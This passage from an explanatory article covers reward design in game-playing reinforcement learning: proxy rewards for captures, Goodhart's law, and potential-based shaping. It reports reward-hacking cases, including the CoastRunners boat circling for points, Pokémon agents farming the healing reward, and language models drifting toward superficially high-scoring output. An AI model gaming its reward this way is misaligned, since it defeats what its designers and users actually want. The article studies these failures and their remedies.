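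The evidence for a causal link is weaker. The strong programs reached the whole profession at about the same time, so there was no comparable group without them. The researchers also used a Go program to judge the quality of play, so players who adopted its ideas would score better even where those ideas were mistaken. And if the programs did cause the improvement, the players may have benefited mainly from having a very strong program at home, regardless of its training method.

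Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for specific ideas that AlphaZero could teach. They began with AlphaZero's search, comparing the line of play it preferred with lines it had examined and judged worse. For each comparison, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line:

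v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are lists of the network's activations after t moves of the better and worse lines, and v is a list of weights that represents the idea. Of the choices of v that met this condition, the researchers picked one whose weights had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most of them zero. They reversed the inequality to find ideas about what to avoid.

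A list of weights can meet the condition without representing anything useful, so the researchers kept an idea only if it passed two more tests. Examples of it had to help another AI program learn to play similar positions, and it had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

In one of the resulting examples, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, even though it relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond.

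The researchers then tested four leading grandmasters on positions of this kind, showed them examples of AlphaZero's moves, and tested them again. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. The study shows that some of the machine's unfamiliar ideas can be taught through examples. But only four people took part, and Schut and colleagues measured agreement with AlphaZero, so the study doesn't establish that the grandmasters went on to win more games.

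Other chess networks also seem to contain ideas that are hard to describe in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of a grandmaster-level network represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. The researchers did not test whether people could learn from those layers.

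### How much of this is due to the reward?

AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish doesn't show how much the reward contributed, because the two programs also searched and judged positions differently. Much of the new play could have come from AlphaZero's large neural network, which ran on specialised chips, or from its more selective search, which examined about 60,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

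The match between AlphaGo Zero and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol has similar problems. AlphaGo used networks with 13 layers, while AlphaGo Zero had a single network with more than 40. AlphaGo Zero also searched before every move in training, whereas AlphaGo searched only in matches after training. Both programs learned from wins and losses, so the 100–0 score is weak evidence about the choice of reward. The same is true of the 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master, in which AlphaGo Zero also had a larger network and longer training.

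AlphaGo had one network trained to predict human moves and another that started as a copy of it and was then trained to win. When the two played each other without search, the network trained to win took more than 80% of the games. It also won 85% of its games against a Go program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. Neither search nor network size can explain the gain over the original. The second network had more training, but that training rewarded it only for winning.

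In a similar comparison from backgammon, TD-Gammon 1.0 and Neurogammon both used neural networks with the same expert inputs. Neurogammon learned to match expert moves, while TD-Gammon learned from the results of its own games and became much stronger. The difference in training data still matters here, because self-play can supply as many games as computing time allows, while recorded expert games are limited.

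Agents also need enough variety in their games to discover good strategies. Tesauro credits some of TD-Gammon's success to the dice, which forced it into positions it would not have chosen. He warns that in a game without chance, a program that learns by self-play may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that seems to work when it plays itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. AlphaZero's designers added random variation to its training games, and without something similar, rewarding only the result might have produced far fewer new strategies.

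These comparisons support the claim that learning from results can take an agent beyond the experts it would otherwise imitate. They are less direct evidence about proxy rewards, because an agent rewarded for captures can choose how to make them, while one trained to copy expert moves learns a whole style of play. None of them includes a second agent with the same network, search and training time but a reward for captured pieces, so they can't show how many of AlphaZero's sacrifices such a reward would have prevented.

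## What goes wrong when captured pieces or points are rewarded?

One of the first programs to learn a game had no reward for winning. Arthur Samuel described it in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position with a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. It learned all the weights from its own games except the one on piece advantage, which Samuel fixed. Piece advantage was how many more pieces the program had than its opponent, with a king counted as one and a half ordinary pieces.

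A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent with no legal move. Samuel's program checked for this separately, so it could play a win that it found by looking ahead, but its learning used piece advantage as a substitute for winning. Samuel called the piece-advantage term "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, and learning would have made it better at losing its pieces.

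### Scores with no link to winning

After each of its moves, Samuel's program compared its score for the previous position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. It then adjusted its weights to bring the earlier score closer to the later one. This is nearly temporal-difference learning, but there was no final reward, so the scores only had to be consistent with one another.

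A score can be consistent from move to move and still be useless. Samuel gave the example of a score that counts the squares on the board. The count never changes, so the program would find no error to correct, but it carries no information about who is winning. He believed that the fixed weight on piece advantage prevented such useless scores. Sutton and Barto disagree, because the program could learn other weights that cancel the fixed one. Suppose the fixed term adds 4 points for each extra piece, and an adjustable feature rises by 1 with each extra piece. If the program gives that feature a weight of −4, the two terms always add up to 0.

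Samuel saw learning go wrong. In training, his program played as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won or was ahead when the game stopped, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. If Alpha lost or was behind, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. Game results therefore helped decide which weights the program kept, but they did not directly determine the value of any position.

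Samuel thought this drastic step was necessary because Alpha could get stuck with weights that no small change would improve. Sutton and Barto suggest that Alpha's scores may instead have become consistent with one another while having little to do with winning. Samuel's published results fit either explanation. Alpha won 16 and lost 12 of the first series of 28 games. During that series, at least twenty different features had the largest weight at some point.

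The program still became what Samuel called a better-than-average player. It usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead, but after 28 games it had not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king sheltered in a particular corner. In an unfinished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel recalled that even players below master strength learned to lead a later version into positions it handled very badly. He blamed the program's learning method and did not single out the piece-advantage term.

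### The price of a piece

A designer can reward the game's result as well as captures, but then has to decide how large the capture bonus can be without leading the agent to put captures ahead of winning.

Suppose a chess agent receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a bonus of c for each net piece it captures, counting pawns as pieces. Policy A wins 60% of its games and finishes two pieces ahead on average. Policy B wins 50% and finishes eight ahead. If there are no draws, the expected rewards are:

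A: 0.6 − 0.4 + 2c = 0.2 + 2c

B: 0.5 − 0.5 + 8c = 8c

| Bonus per piece, c | Reward for policy A | Reward for policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1/30 (about 0.033) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Policy B earns more when 6c exceeds 0.2, that is, when c exceeds 1/30. Above that value, an agent that starts with policy A and increases its reward may win fewer games.

A bonus below 1/30 isn't necessarily safe, because that threshold applies only to these two policies. A policy that wins 59.9% of its games and finishes three pieces ahead earns more than A once c exceeds 0.002. Other policies may win slightly less often still and earn more than A at an even smaller bonus.

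However, a small bonus can do only limited damage. Each side in chess has 15 pieces and pawns that the opponent can capture, so net captures in a game range from −15 to 15. Two policies can therefore differ by at most 30 net captures, and an agent that maximises its total reward will give up at most 30c in expected result. Without draws, that is 15c in the probability of winning. If c is 0.001, the agent can lose at most 1.5 percentage points. If c is 0.1, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points, so it offers no protection.

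### Why captures stop predicting wins

Designers reward captures because the player who captures more pieces usually wins. But that pattern comes from games between people who were trying to win and mostly took pieces when it helped them. An agent rewarded for captures will also take pieces those players would have left alone, and their games contain little evidence about how those captures turn out.

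Even a very strong correlation can fail in this way. Suppose a designer records 1,000 moments of ordinary play in a racing game. In 500 of them, the player gains one point and moves one unit closer to the finish. In 499, neither changes. In the remaining one, the player gains two points but moves back one unit. The correlation between points and progress is 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But if an agent rewarded for points learns to repeat that rare moment, it will collect points at the highest possible rate while moving steadily away from the finish.

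This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about the problem in monetary policy in 1975. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of language models. Early in training, outputs that earn a high reward are usually good. Later, the model moves towards unfamiliar kinds of output, whose scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

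Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could affect a chess agent rewarded for captures:

- In the regressional variant, the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal. The policy with the most captures probably owes some of them to luck or greed, so it is likely to win less often than its captures suggest.
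- In the extremal variant, the relationship changes at unusual values. Being a piece or two ahead generally helps, but an agent that hunts down every last pawn may neglect its king.
- In the causal variant, the proxy accompanies the goal without causing it. A player with a winning attack often picks up pieces along the way, but picking up pieces doesn't create a winning attack.
- In the adversarial variant, someone else takes advantage of the proxy. An opponent who knows that the agent likes captures can offer it pieces as bait.

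### Rewards that never run out

A chess agent that gives up wins for captures eventually runs out of pieces to take. In many video games, however, sources of points reappear, so an agent may abandon the goal and keep collecting the same reward for as long as the game lasts.

The best-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI used to test learning programs. Players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers rewarded their agent with the game's score, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

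OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course in the normal way.

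The agent had learned to do what its reward encouraged. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward as written but defeats its intended purpose. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaped reward that changed the best policy. But according to OpenAI, there was no separate reward for finishing, and the score alone served as a proxy reward.

Adding a reward for finishing might not have been enough. Suppose a boat can earn 50 points by finishing a race in 200 steps, or 1 point every 10 steps by circling. Without discounting, circling earns more after 51 laps. With a discount factor of 0.99, finishing is worth 50 × 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 6.8 points at the start. Circling for ever is worth 0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁹ + 0.99²⁹ + …, or about 9.6 points, so the agent still does better by circling.

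Researchers ran into this problem long before CoastRunners. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a reward for moving towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

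Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a different version of the bicycle problem, with a bonus for staying balanced. That bonus could also lead an agent to ride in circles if turning towards the goal risked a fall. The slides also describe a robot footballer rewarded for reaching the ball as well as for scoring, a case that Ng, Harada and Russell discussed in 1999. If a goal is worth 1 and a touch 0.01, a player that touches the ball 101 times without scoring gets more reward than one that scores immediately. Designers can remove such loops by deducting the reward for progress whenever the agent loses that progress.

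### Pokémon agents that heal or explore too much

Agents can trade away the goal and collect repeatable rewards in the same game, as Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, found. In *Pokémon Red*, the player explores a large world with up to six creatures and uses them to fight other trainers. The researchers set their agents a series of milestones covering roughly the first fifth of the game. Even that took tens of thousands of button presses, so they rewarded several kinds of progress:

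| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Won an important battle or completed a step of a quest | 2 |
| Visited a new square on the map | 0.005 |
| Restored a creature's health | 2.5 × the fraction of its full health restored |
| Raised its creatures' levels | 0.5 per level up to a total of 22, then 0.125 |

The researchers reduced the reward for levels above 22 to discourage agents from endlessly fighting wild creatures to gain levels. The healing reward had a less obvious flaw. Agents gained reward when a creature recovered health but lost no reward when it took damage. If a creature lost nearly all its health and recovered it, the agent could earn almost 2.5, more than it got for winning an important battle. It could then let the creature take damage and earn the reward again.

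Most of the agents started with the creature Squirtle. When the researchers had agents start with Bulbasaur instead, 94% beat the first major opponent, Brock, and reached the cave beyond him. But none got through the cave to the next city, which between 53% and 93% of the other agents reached. Pleines and colleagues attribute the failure to agents exploiting the healing reward. Results varied widely between training runs, but this difference is too large to dismiss easily as noise.

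The reward for new squares caused a different problem. An agent could collect it only once per square in each game, so walking in circles didn't help. Normally, 400 new squares were worth as much as one important event. When the researchers multiplied the reward for squares by ten, that number fell to 40, and the agents rarely beat Brock. They explored almost exclusively, avoiding battles and menus to spend their limited time walking.

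But when the researchers removed the reward for new squares, the agents reached none of the milestones. *PokeRL* (2026), another project on the same game, reports that agents also failed to improve when only rare events earned a reward. In a game this long, agents may need some intermediate reward to learn at all, so designers have to find one that agents won't pursue at the expense of the game's actual goal.

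### Can a proxy be completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when training on a proxy could make an agent worse. They compare the proxy with the true reward, which represents what the designer really wants. The two are hackable if there is any pair of policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

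Here J₁ is a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ is its expected return under the proxy. If the true reward is the result of a chess game and the proxy is the number of net captures, policies A and B are such a pair because A wins more often but B has more net captures. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent can't get worse at its real task by improving on the proxy.

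A proxy can leave out something of value and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it can never increase its reward by cleaning fewer rooms. If it gets a reward only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

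Even the reward for two rooms becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room, rather than always cleaning it or always leaving it. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only one day in ten, earns an average of 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, but does so every day, earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The owner should prefer the second robot, but the first earns the higher proxy reward.

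Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can use any policy, including those that involve chance, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

The proof is simplest if the agent can choose one of two policies at random before each game and keep to it throughout. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on which policy is best and which is worst. A third policy lies 60% of the way from worst to best on the true reward, but 80% of the way on the proxy. An agent that uses the best policy in 70% of games and the worst in 30% lies 70% of the way up on both scales, so it is better than the third policy on the true reward but worse on the proxy. A designer can rule out such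 reversals only if every policy lies at the same point on both scales, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that come very close to the highest proxy reward, or only policies that rarely act at random. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy always exists that isn't just another version of the true reward. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

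This definition of safety is very strict, because a single reversal makes a proxy hackable even if the difference is tiny or the agent would never learn either policy. A chess bonus of 0.001 per piece could fail the test, although it can't lower the agent's chance of winning by more than 1.5 percentage points. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. The theorem shows that designers can rarely hope for a perfect proxy, but not how much harm an imperfect one will do.

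### More training can make the agent worse

The harm a proxy reward does can depend on how capable the agent is. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' abilities by changing their model size, how finely they could control their actions, the noise in their observations, and their training time. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

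Sometimes the true reward fell sharply when an agent passed a certain level of capability and began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. They are hard to anticipate because the proxy may look reliable in every test with a weaker agent. Skalse and colleagues report that reward hacking occurred in five of the nine settings that Pan's team tested.

The proxy and the true reward can also rise together at first, before the true reward falls. A beginner rewarded for captures might first learn to protect its own pieces and take undefended ones, and so win more games. It could reach policy A, with 60% wins and two net captures, and then continue to policy B, with 50% wins and eight net captures. The designer would have done better to stop training at policy A.

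*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a rule for deciding when to stop training. It treats the proxy and the true reward as two directions with an angle between them. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, an agent moving in the direction of the proxy improves on both at first. Eventually it reaches a limit, such as having no more pieces it can take safely. It must then change direction to increase the proxy further, and the true reward may start to fall. A designer who knows how large the angle could be can stop training before a fall becomes possible.

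In every experiment, the rule prevented the true reward from falling. But because it has to allow for the worst case, it often stopped training while the true reward could still have risen. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

Another approach is to compare the trained agent with behaviour that the designer already considers acceptable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this behaviour the base policy, which in one of its examples is typical human driving. The paper requires only that the proxy and the true reward correlate while an agent follows the base policy. Reward hacking means that training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. If the base policy wins 55% of its chess games, an agent that ends up with policy B has hacked its reward, while one that ends up with policy A has improved.

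The racing example with a correlation of 0.98 meets this definition of a proxy, so even a high correlation doesn't prevent hacking. The designer can reduce the risk by training the agent to stay close to the base policy, where the correlation still holds. But that would make it harder for the agent to discover strategies as unfamiliar as AlphaZero's.

More recent theory has focused on language models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) measures how much is lost by training a model on a proxy instead of the ideal reward. It uses this comparison to explain why combining several imperfect reward models can reduce reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) divides existing remedies into those that correct the reward, those that restrain training on a fixed proxy, and those that involve people directly.

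### When a proxy is good enough

Proxy rewards often work, as OpenAI says in its account of the CoastRunners boat. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, designers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. Samuel's program learned to play reasonably well with piece advantage as its guide. The *Pokémon Red* agents needed a reward for exploration to make progress, and most of them still beat Brock when that reward was small. OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2, also received many intermediate rewards.

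A proxy reward is least likely to cause trouble if the agent can collect only a limited amount of it and the total is small compared with the reward for winning. A chess bonus of 0.001 per piece meets both conditions. The healing reward in *Pokémon Red* met neither, because agents could collect it repeatedly and a single full recovery was worth more than an important battle.

A designer can also rely more on a proxy if the agent's play will stay close to the kind of play where the proxy was a good guide to winning. That may be true of a short training run or an agent with few available actions. It is much less likely after millions of games of self-play, which give the agent many chances to find the rare situations where a higher proxy score doesn't help it win.

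It also helps if the designer can measure the real goal separately, which in chess means counting wins. A designer who rewards captures can regularly test the agent against a fixed set of opponents, then reduce the bonus or return to an earlier copy if the agent starts to win less often. A similar test would have quickly shown that the CoastRunners agent was scoring highly without finishing races.

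## Can intermediate rewards help without changing the goal?

A designer can keep a capture bonus fairly harmless by making it tiny, but a tiny bonus also gives the agent little guidance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to pay intermediate rewards of any size without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every position s a score Φ(s), known as its potential, and adds this reward to each move:

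F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the position before the move, s′ is the position after it, and γ is the discount factor in the agent's return. Researchers call this potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back. The potential can be almost any function of the position, but a finished game must have a potential of 0.

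### A knight, a queen and the end of the game

Suppose a chess agent's potential is 0.1 times its material balance, with a knight worth 3 points and a queen worth 9. Rewards are not discounted. Material is level at the start, so the potential is 0. The agent wins a knight, later loses its queen, and the game ends with no further captures.

| Event | Material balance | New potential | Potential-based reward | Reward for captures alone |
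|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wins a knight | +3 | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The agent loses its queen | −6 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| The game ends | – | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | +0.3 |

The agent also receives the outcome reward. With potential-based shaping, its total reward is 1 if it wins this game and −1 if it loses. With a reward for captures alone, the total is 0.3 higher in either case, and would be higher still if the agent had taken more pieces.

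A plain bonus of 0.1 per point of material won or lost discourages queen sacrifices. Potential-based shaping gives exactly the same rewards until the last move, but when the game ends, the agent gets back the 0.9 it lost with the queen, so even a small increase in the chance of winning justifies the sacrifice. If the agent finishes ahead on material, the final reward subtracts what it gained.

The intermediate rewards can still speed up learning because they arrive early. A beginner that leaves its queen undefended loses 0.9 in reward as soon as the opponent takes it, perhaps thirty moves before the game ends.

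### Why the best policy stays the same

The cancellation in the table happens in every game. If a game passes through positions s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and there is no discount, the shaping rewards add up to:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that, for games that end, the same cancellation with a discount leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Since Φ(sₙ) is 0, the total is always −Φ(s₀). The agent's moves can't affect the starting position, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

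The γ in the formula is necessary for this to work. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, but the designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) by mistake. An agent that wins a knight and gives it back ten moves later gains 0.3 and then loses 0.3 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.271. The agent has a net gain of 0.029 even though it is no closer to winning, and in a video game it might be able to repeat this. The correct formula removes the gain by giving slightly less reward for the knight and deducting 0.003 for each move on which the agent keeps it.

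Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the original paper, gives another proof, which compares the moves available in a single position. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect after making move a in position s, and let Q′(s, a) be the same quantity with shaping. Then:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

If three moves have values of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, and the position has a potential of 0.3, shaping subtracts 0.3 from each value, giving 0.1, 0 and −0.5. The order of the moves and the gaps between them stay the same. Klassen notes that the equation holds for any policy, so potential-based shaping also preserves policies that are nearly optimal. If a policy's return is within 0.02 of the best possible return with shaping, it is also within 0.02 of the best possible return without shaping.

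Ng and colleagues also proved that for any added reward without this form, there is some game in which it changes the best policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) constructs an example with three positions. The agent can go straight from the first to the third, or go through the second. Suppose the direct route has a true reward of 0.05 and the longer route has none, so the agent should go straight. If the added rewards total 0.1 on the longer route and 0 on the direct one, the longer route becomes the better choice, at 0.1 against 0.05.

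Other bonuses can also leave the best policy unchanged in some games. A designer who knew exactly how a game worked could check whether a particular bonus was safe. The potential-based form is useful because it needs no such check.

### What counts as the end

A finished game must have a potential of 0, which is easy to overlook because a formula such as 0.1 times the material balance also gives a number for the final position. If the designer keeps that number, the agent's total reward is the result plus 0.1 times its final material balance. An agent that draws by stalemating its opponent while a queen and a rook ahead then receives 0 + 1.4 = 1.4, more than the 1 it would receive for giving checkmate with level material.

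Grześ illustrates the same error with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. On the last move, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the worse ending earns more whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last move, but the problem then arises one move earlier. The agent could be rewarded for reaching a high-potential position just before the end, and that potential would never be subtracted.

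The final position's potential must be 0 even when the designer stops a game early. If AlphaZero's designers had used potential-based shaping, for example, they would have had to assign a potential of 0 to the position where they stopped a very long training game. The same position could keep its normal potential in any game that continued.

### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find that policy in the time available. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) clarifies this limit by comparing two agents that use temporal-difference learning. One receives potential-based rewards. The other receives no intermediate rewards, but each position's potential is added to its initial estimates for that position. Wiewiora proves that if the two agents have the same experiences, they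 change their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose each move with the same probability, as long as their choices depend only on the differences between estimates.

Suppose each agent makes a move from a position with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 0.3, with no outcome reward and no discount. The first agent starts with estimates of 0 for both positions. It receives a shaping reward of 0.3, so its error is 0.3 + 0 − 0 = 0.3. The second agent starts with estimates of 0 and 0.3 and receives no reward, so its error is 0 + 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

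Potential-based shaping therefore has the same effect as v₀(s), the designer's first guess in Sutton and Barto's formula for the value function. Wiewiora cites earlier research on tasks where an agent has to find a goal. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find it can grow exponentially with the size of the task. The time grows much more slowly if the estimates are too high and the task involves no chance. High estimates make the agent explore more, because the estimate for a move falls once the agent has tried it, and untried moves then look better.

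The ideal potential is the true value of each position under the best policy. The immediate expected reward, counting both shaping and outcome, is then 0 for the best move and negative for any worse one, so the agent only has to look one move ahead. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can help too.

Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates on simple grids. In one test, described by Klassen, an agent had to reach the opposite corner and lost 1 point per step. Its moves worked as intended 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The researchers used the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as an estimate of the steps remaining, and set the potential to minus that number. In another test, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential was:

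Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here n is the number of flags collected so far and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 40, an agent with two flags has a potential of −20, and collecting a third flag raises it by 8. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind can greatly reduce learning time. Such potentials let a designer reward subgoals without giving the agent a reason to prefer those subgoals to finishing.

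For a game with few positions, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates directly, since this is simpler. Shaping may still be useful when there are too many positions for a table, because it is harder to make a neural network start with chosen values.

### When other players are learning too

In chess, the best policy depends on how the opponent plays, which changes during self-play. Researchers therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged, however many of the players receive it. If the other players' policies are fixed, shaping changes a player's return by the same amount whatever it does, as in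 a single-player game. Lu and colleagues proved that this holds even if each player has a different potential.

However, a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small cooperative game for two agents. The first agent's opening choice leads either to a safe reward of 9 or to a second stage, where the reward is 10 if both agents choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Both the safe option and successful matching are equilibria.

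Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72 of the 100 training runs. With potentials that encouraged matching, they did so in every run. With potentials that encouraged a mismatch, they learned neither to match nor to mismatch, and settled on the safe reward of 9, because a mismatch was still not an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko then tried a bonus that was not potential-based, a fixed 30 for reaching the mismatch, and the agents learned to mismatch.

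This problem is less serious in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as chess. Lu and colleagues explain that all equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected result. A bad potential can still slow learning, but it can't steer two perfect players towards a worse equilibrium.

Devlin and Kudenko later showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that the potentials can change during training. The reward for a move must use the potential each position had when the agent arrived there. The terms then cancel as before, and the best policies and equilibria remain the same. But shaping is no longer equivalent to an initial guess, since that guess can't include later changes to the potentials.

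### Fading the intermediate rewards out

Another approach is to use ordinary intermediate rewards at the start of training and then remove them. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) did this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. Their agents controlled the joints of simulated bodies, some human-shaped and some four-legged, in four contests, including sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout. A win was worth 1,000 and a loss −1,000.

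A beginner that can't walk has almost no chance of kicking a ball past a defender by moving its joints at random. The researchers therefore began with rewards at every step for basic skills, such as standing up and moving forward. They gradually replaced these with the reward for the result:

rₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)R

Here sₜ is the reward for basic skills at step t, and R is the reward for the result, which the agent receives only at the last step. The weight α falls steadily from 1 to 0. Suppose an agent wins a contest, and the full rewards are 400 for basic skills and 1,000 for winning. When α is 1, it receives only the 400 for skills. When α is 0.5, it receives 200 for skills and 500 for winning. When α is 0, it receives only the 1,000 for winning.

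The reward for basic skills typically lasted for only 10–15% of training. The agents still learned to tackle, duck and fool their opponents, and many of these behaviours had no reward of their own. In the shootout, though, the final reward depended on more than the result. A successful defender received an extra 500 if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing, because the researchers found that this made the defending look more realistic.

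Once the intermediate rewards are gone, the agent trains only for the result, so those rewards no longer affect which policy is best. They can still affect the policy it ends up with, because it begins the last stage of training with the habits it learned earlier and may not find a better style of play if every small change makes it lose more often. The designer also has to decide how quickly to fade out the rewards. If they disappear before the agent can win occasionally, it will again have too few wins to learn from.

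Recent work on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked shows how much intermediate rewards can affect agents' habits. In the version used in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), two players prepare soup and receive a reward of 20 for each delivery. Researchers often add rewards for earlier steps, such as putting an ingredient in a pot. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) tested what happens when two agents have the same reward for deliveries but learned with different intermediate rewards.

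They used six intermediate rewards, each with a weight between 0 and 10. They trained an agent using an existing method for cooperating with unfamiliar partners, and paired it with partners whose reward weights they had chosen at random. They also combined such agents into groups of ten that voted on each action. In one group all ten agents had the same reward weights, and in the others the weights varied.

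| Kitchen | One agent | Ten agents, same weights | Ten agents, random weights | Ten agents, best choice of varied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 131.4 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 54.2 | 78.5 |

The numbers are average rewards for deliveries. Voting alone helped a lot, so the fairest comparison is between the groups of ten. Groups with varied weights did better in all three kitchens, even when the researchers chose the weights at random. Agents that have seen only one set of intermediate rewards therefore seem to learn habits that don't suit partners trained with another set. But the main comparison is between different kinds of shaping, so it doesn't show whether agents trained only on deliveries would have worked together better, or learned to make deliveries at all.

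### Letting results choose the intermediate rewards

A designer can also test the intermediate rewards. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish the designer's measure of success from the reward the agent learns from. They define the optimal reward as the one that produces the most success when a particular agent learns from it in a particular range of environments.

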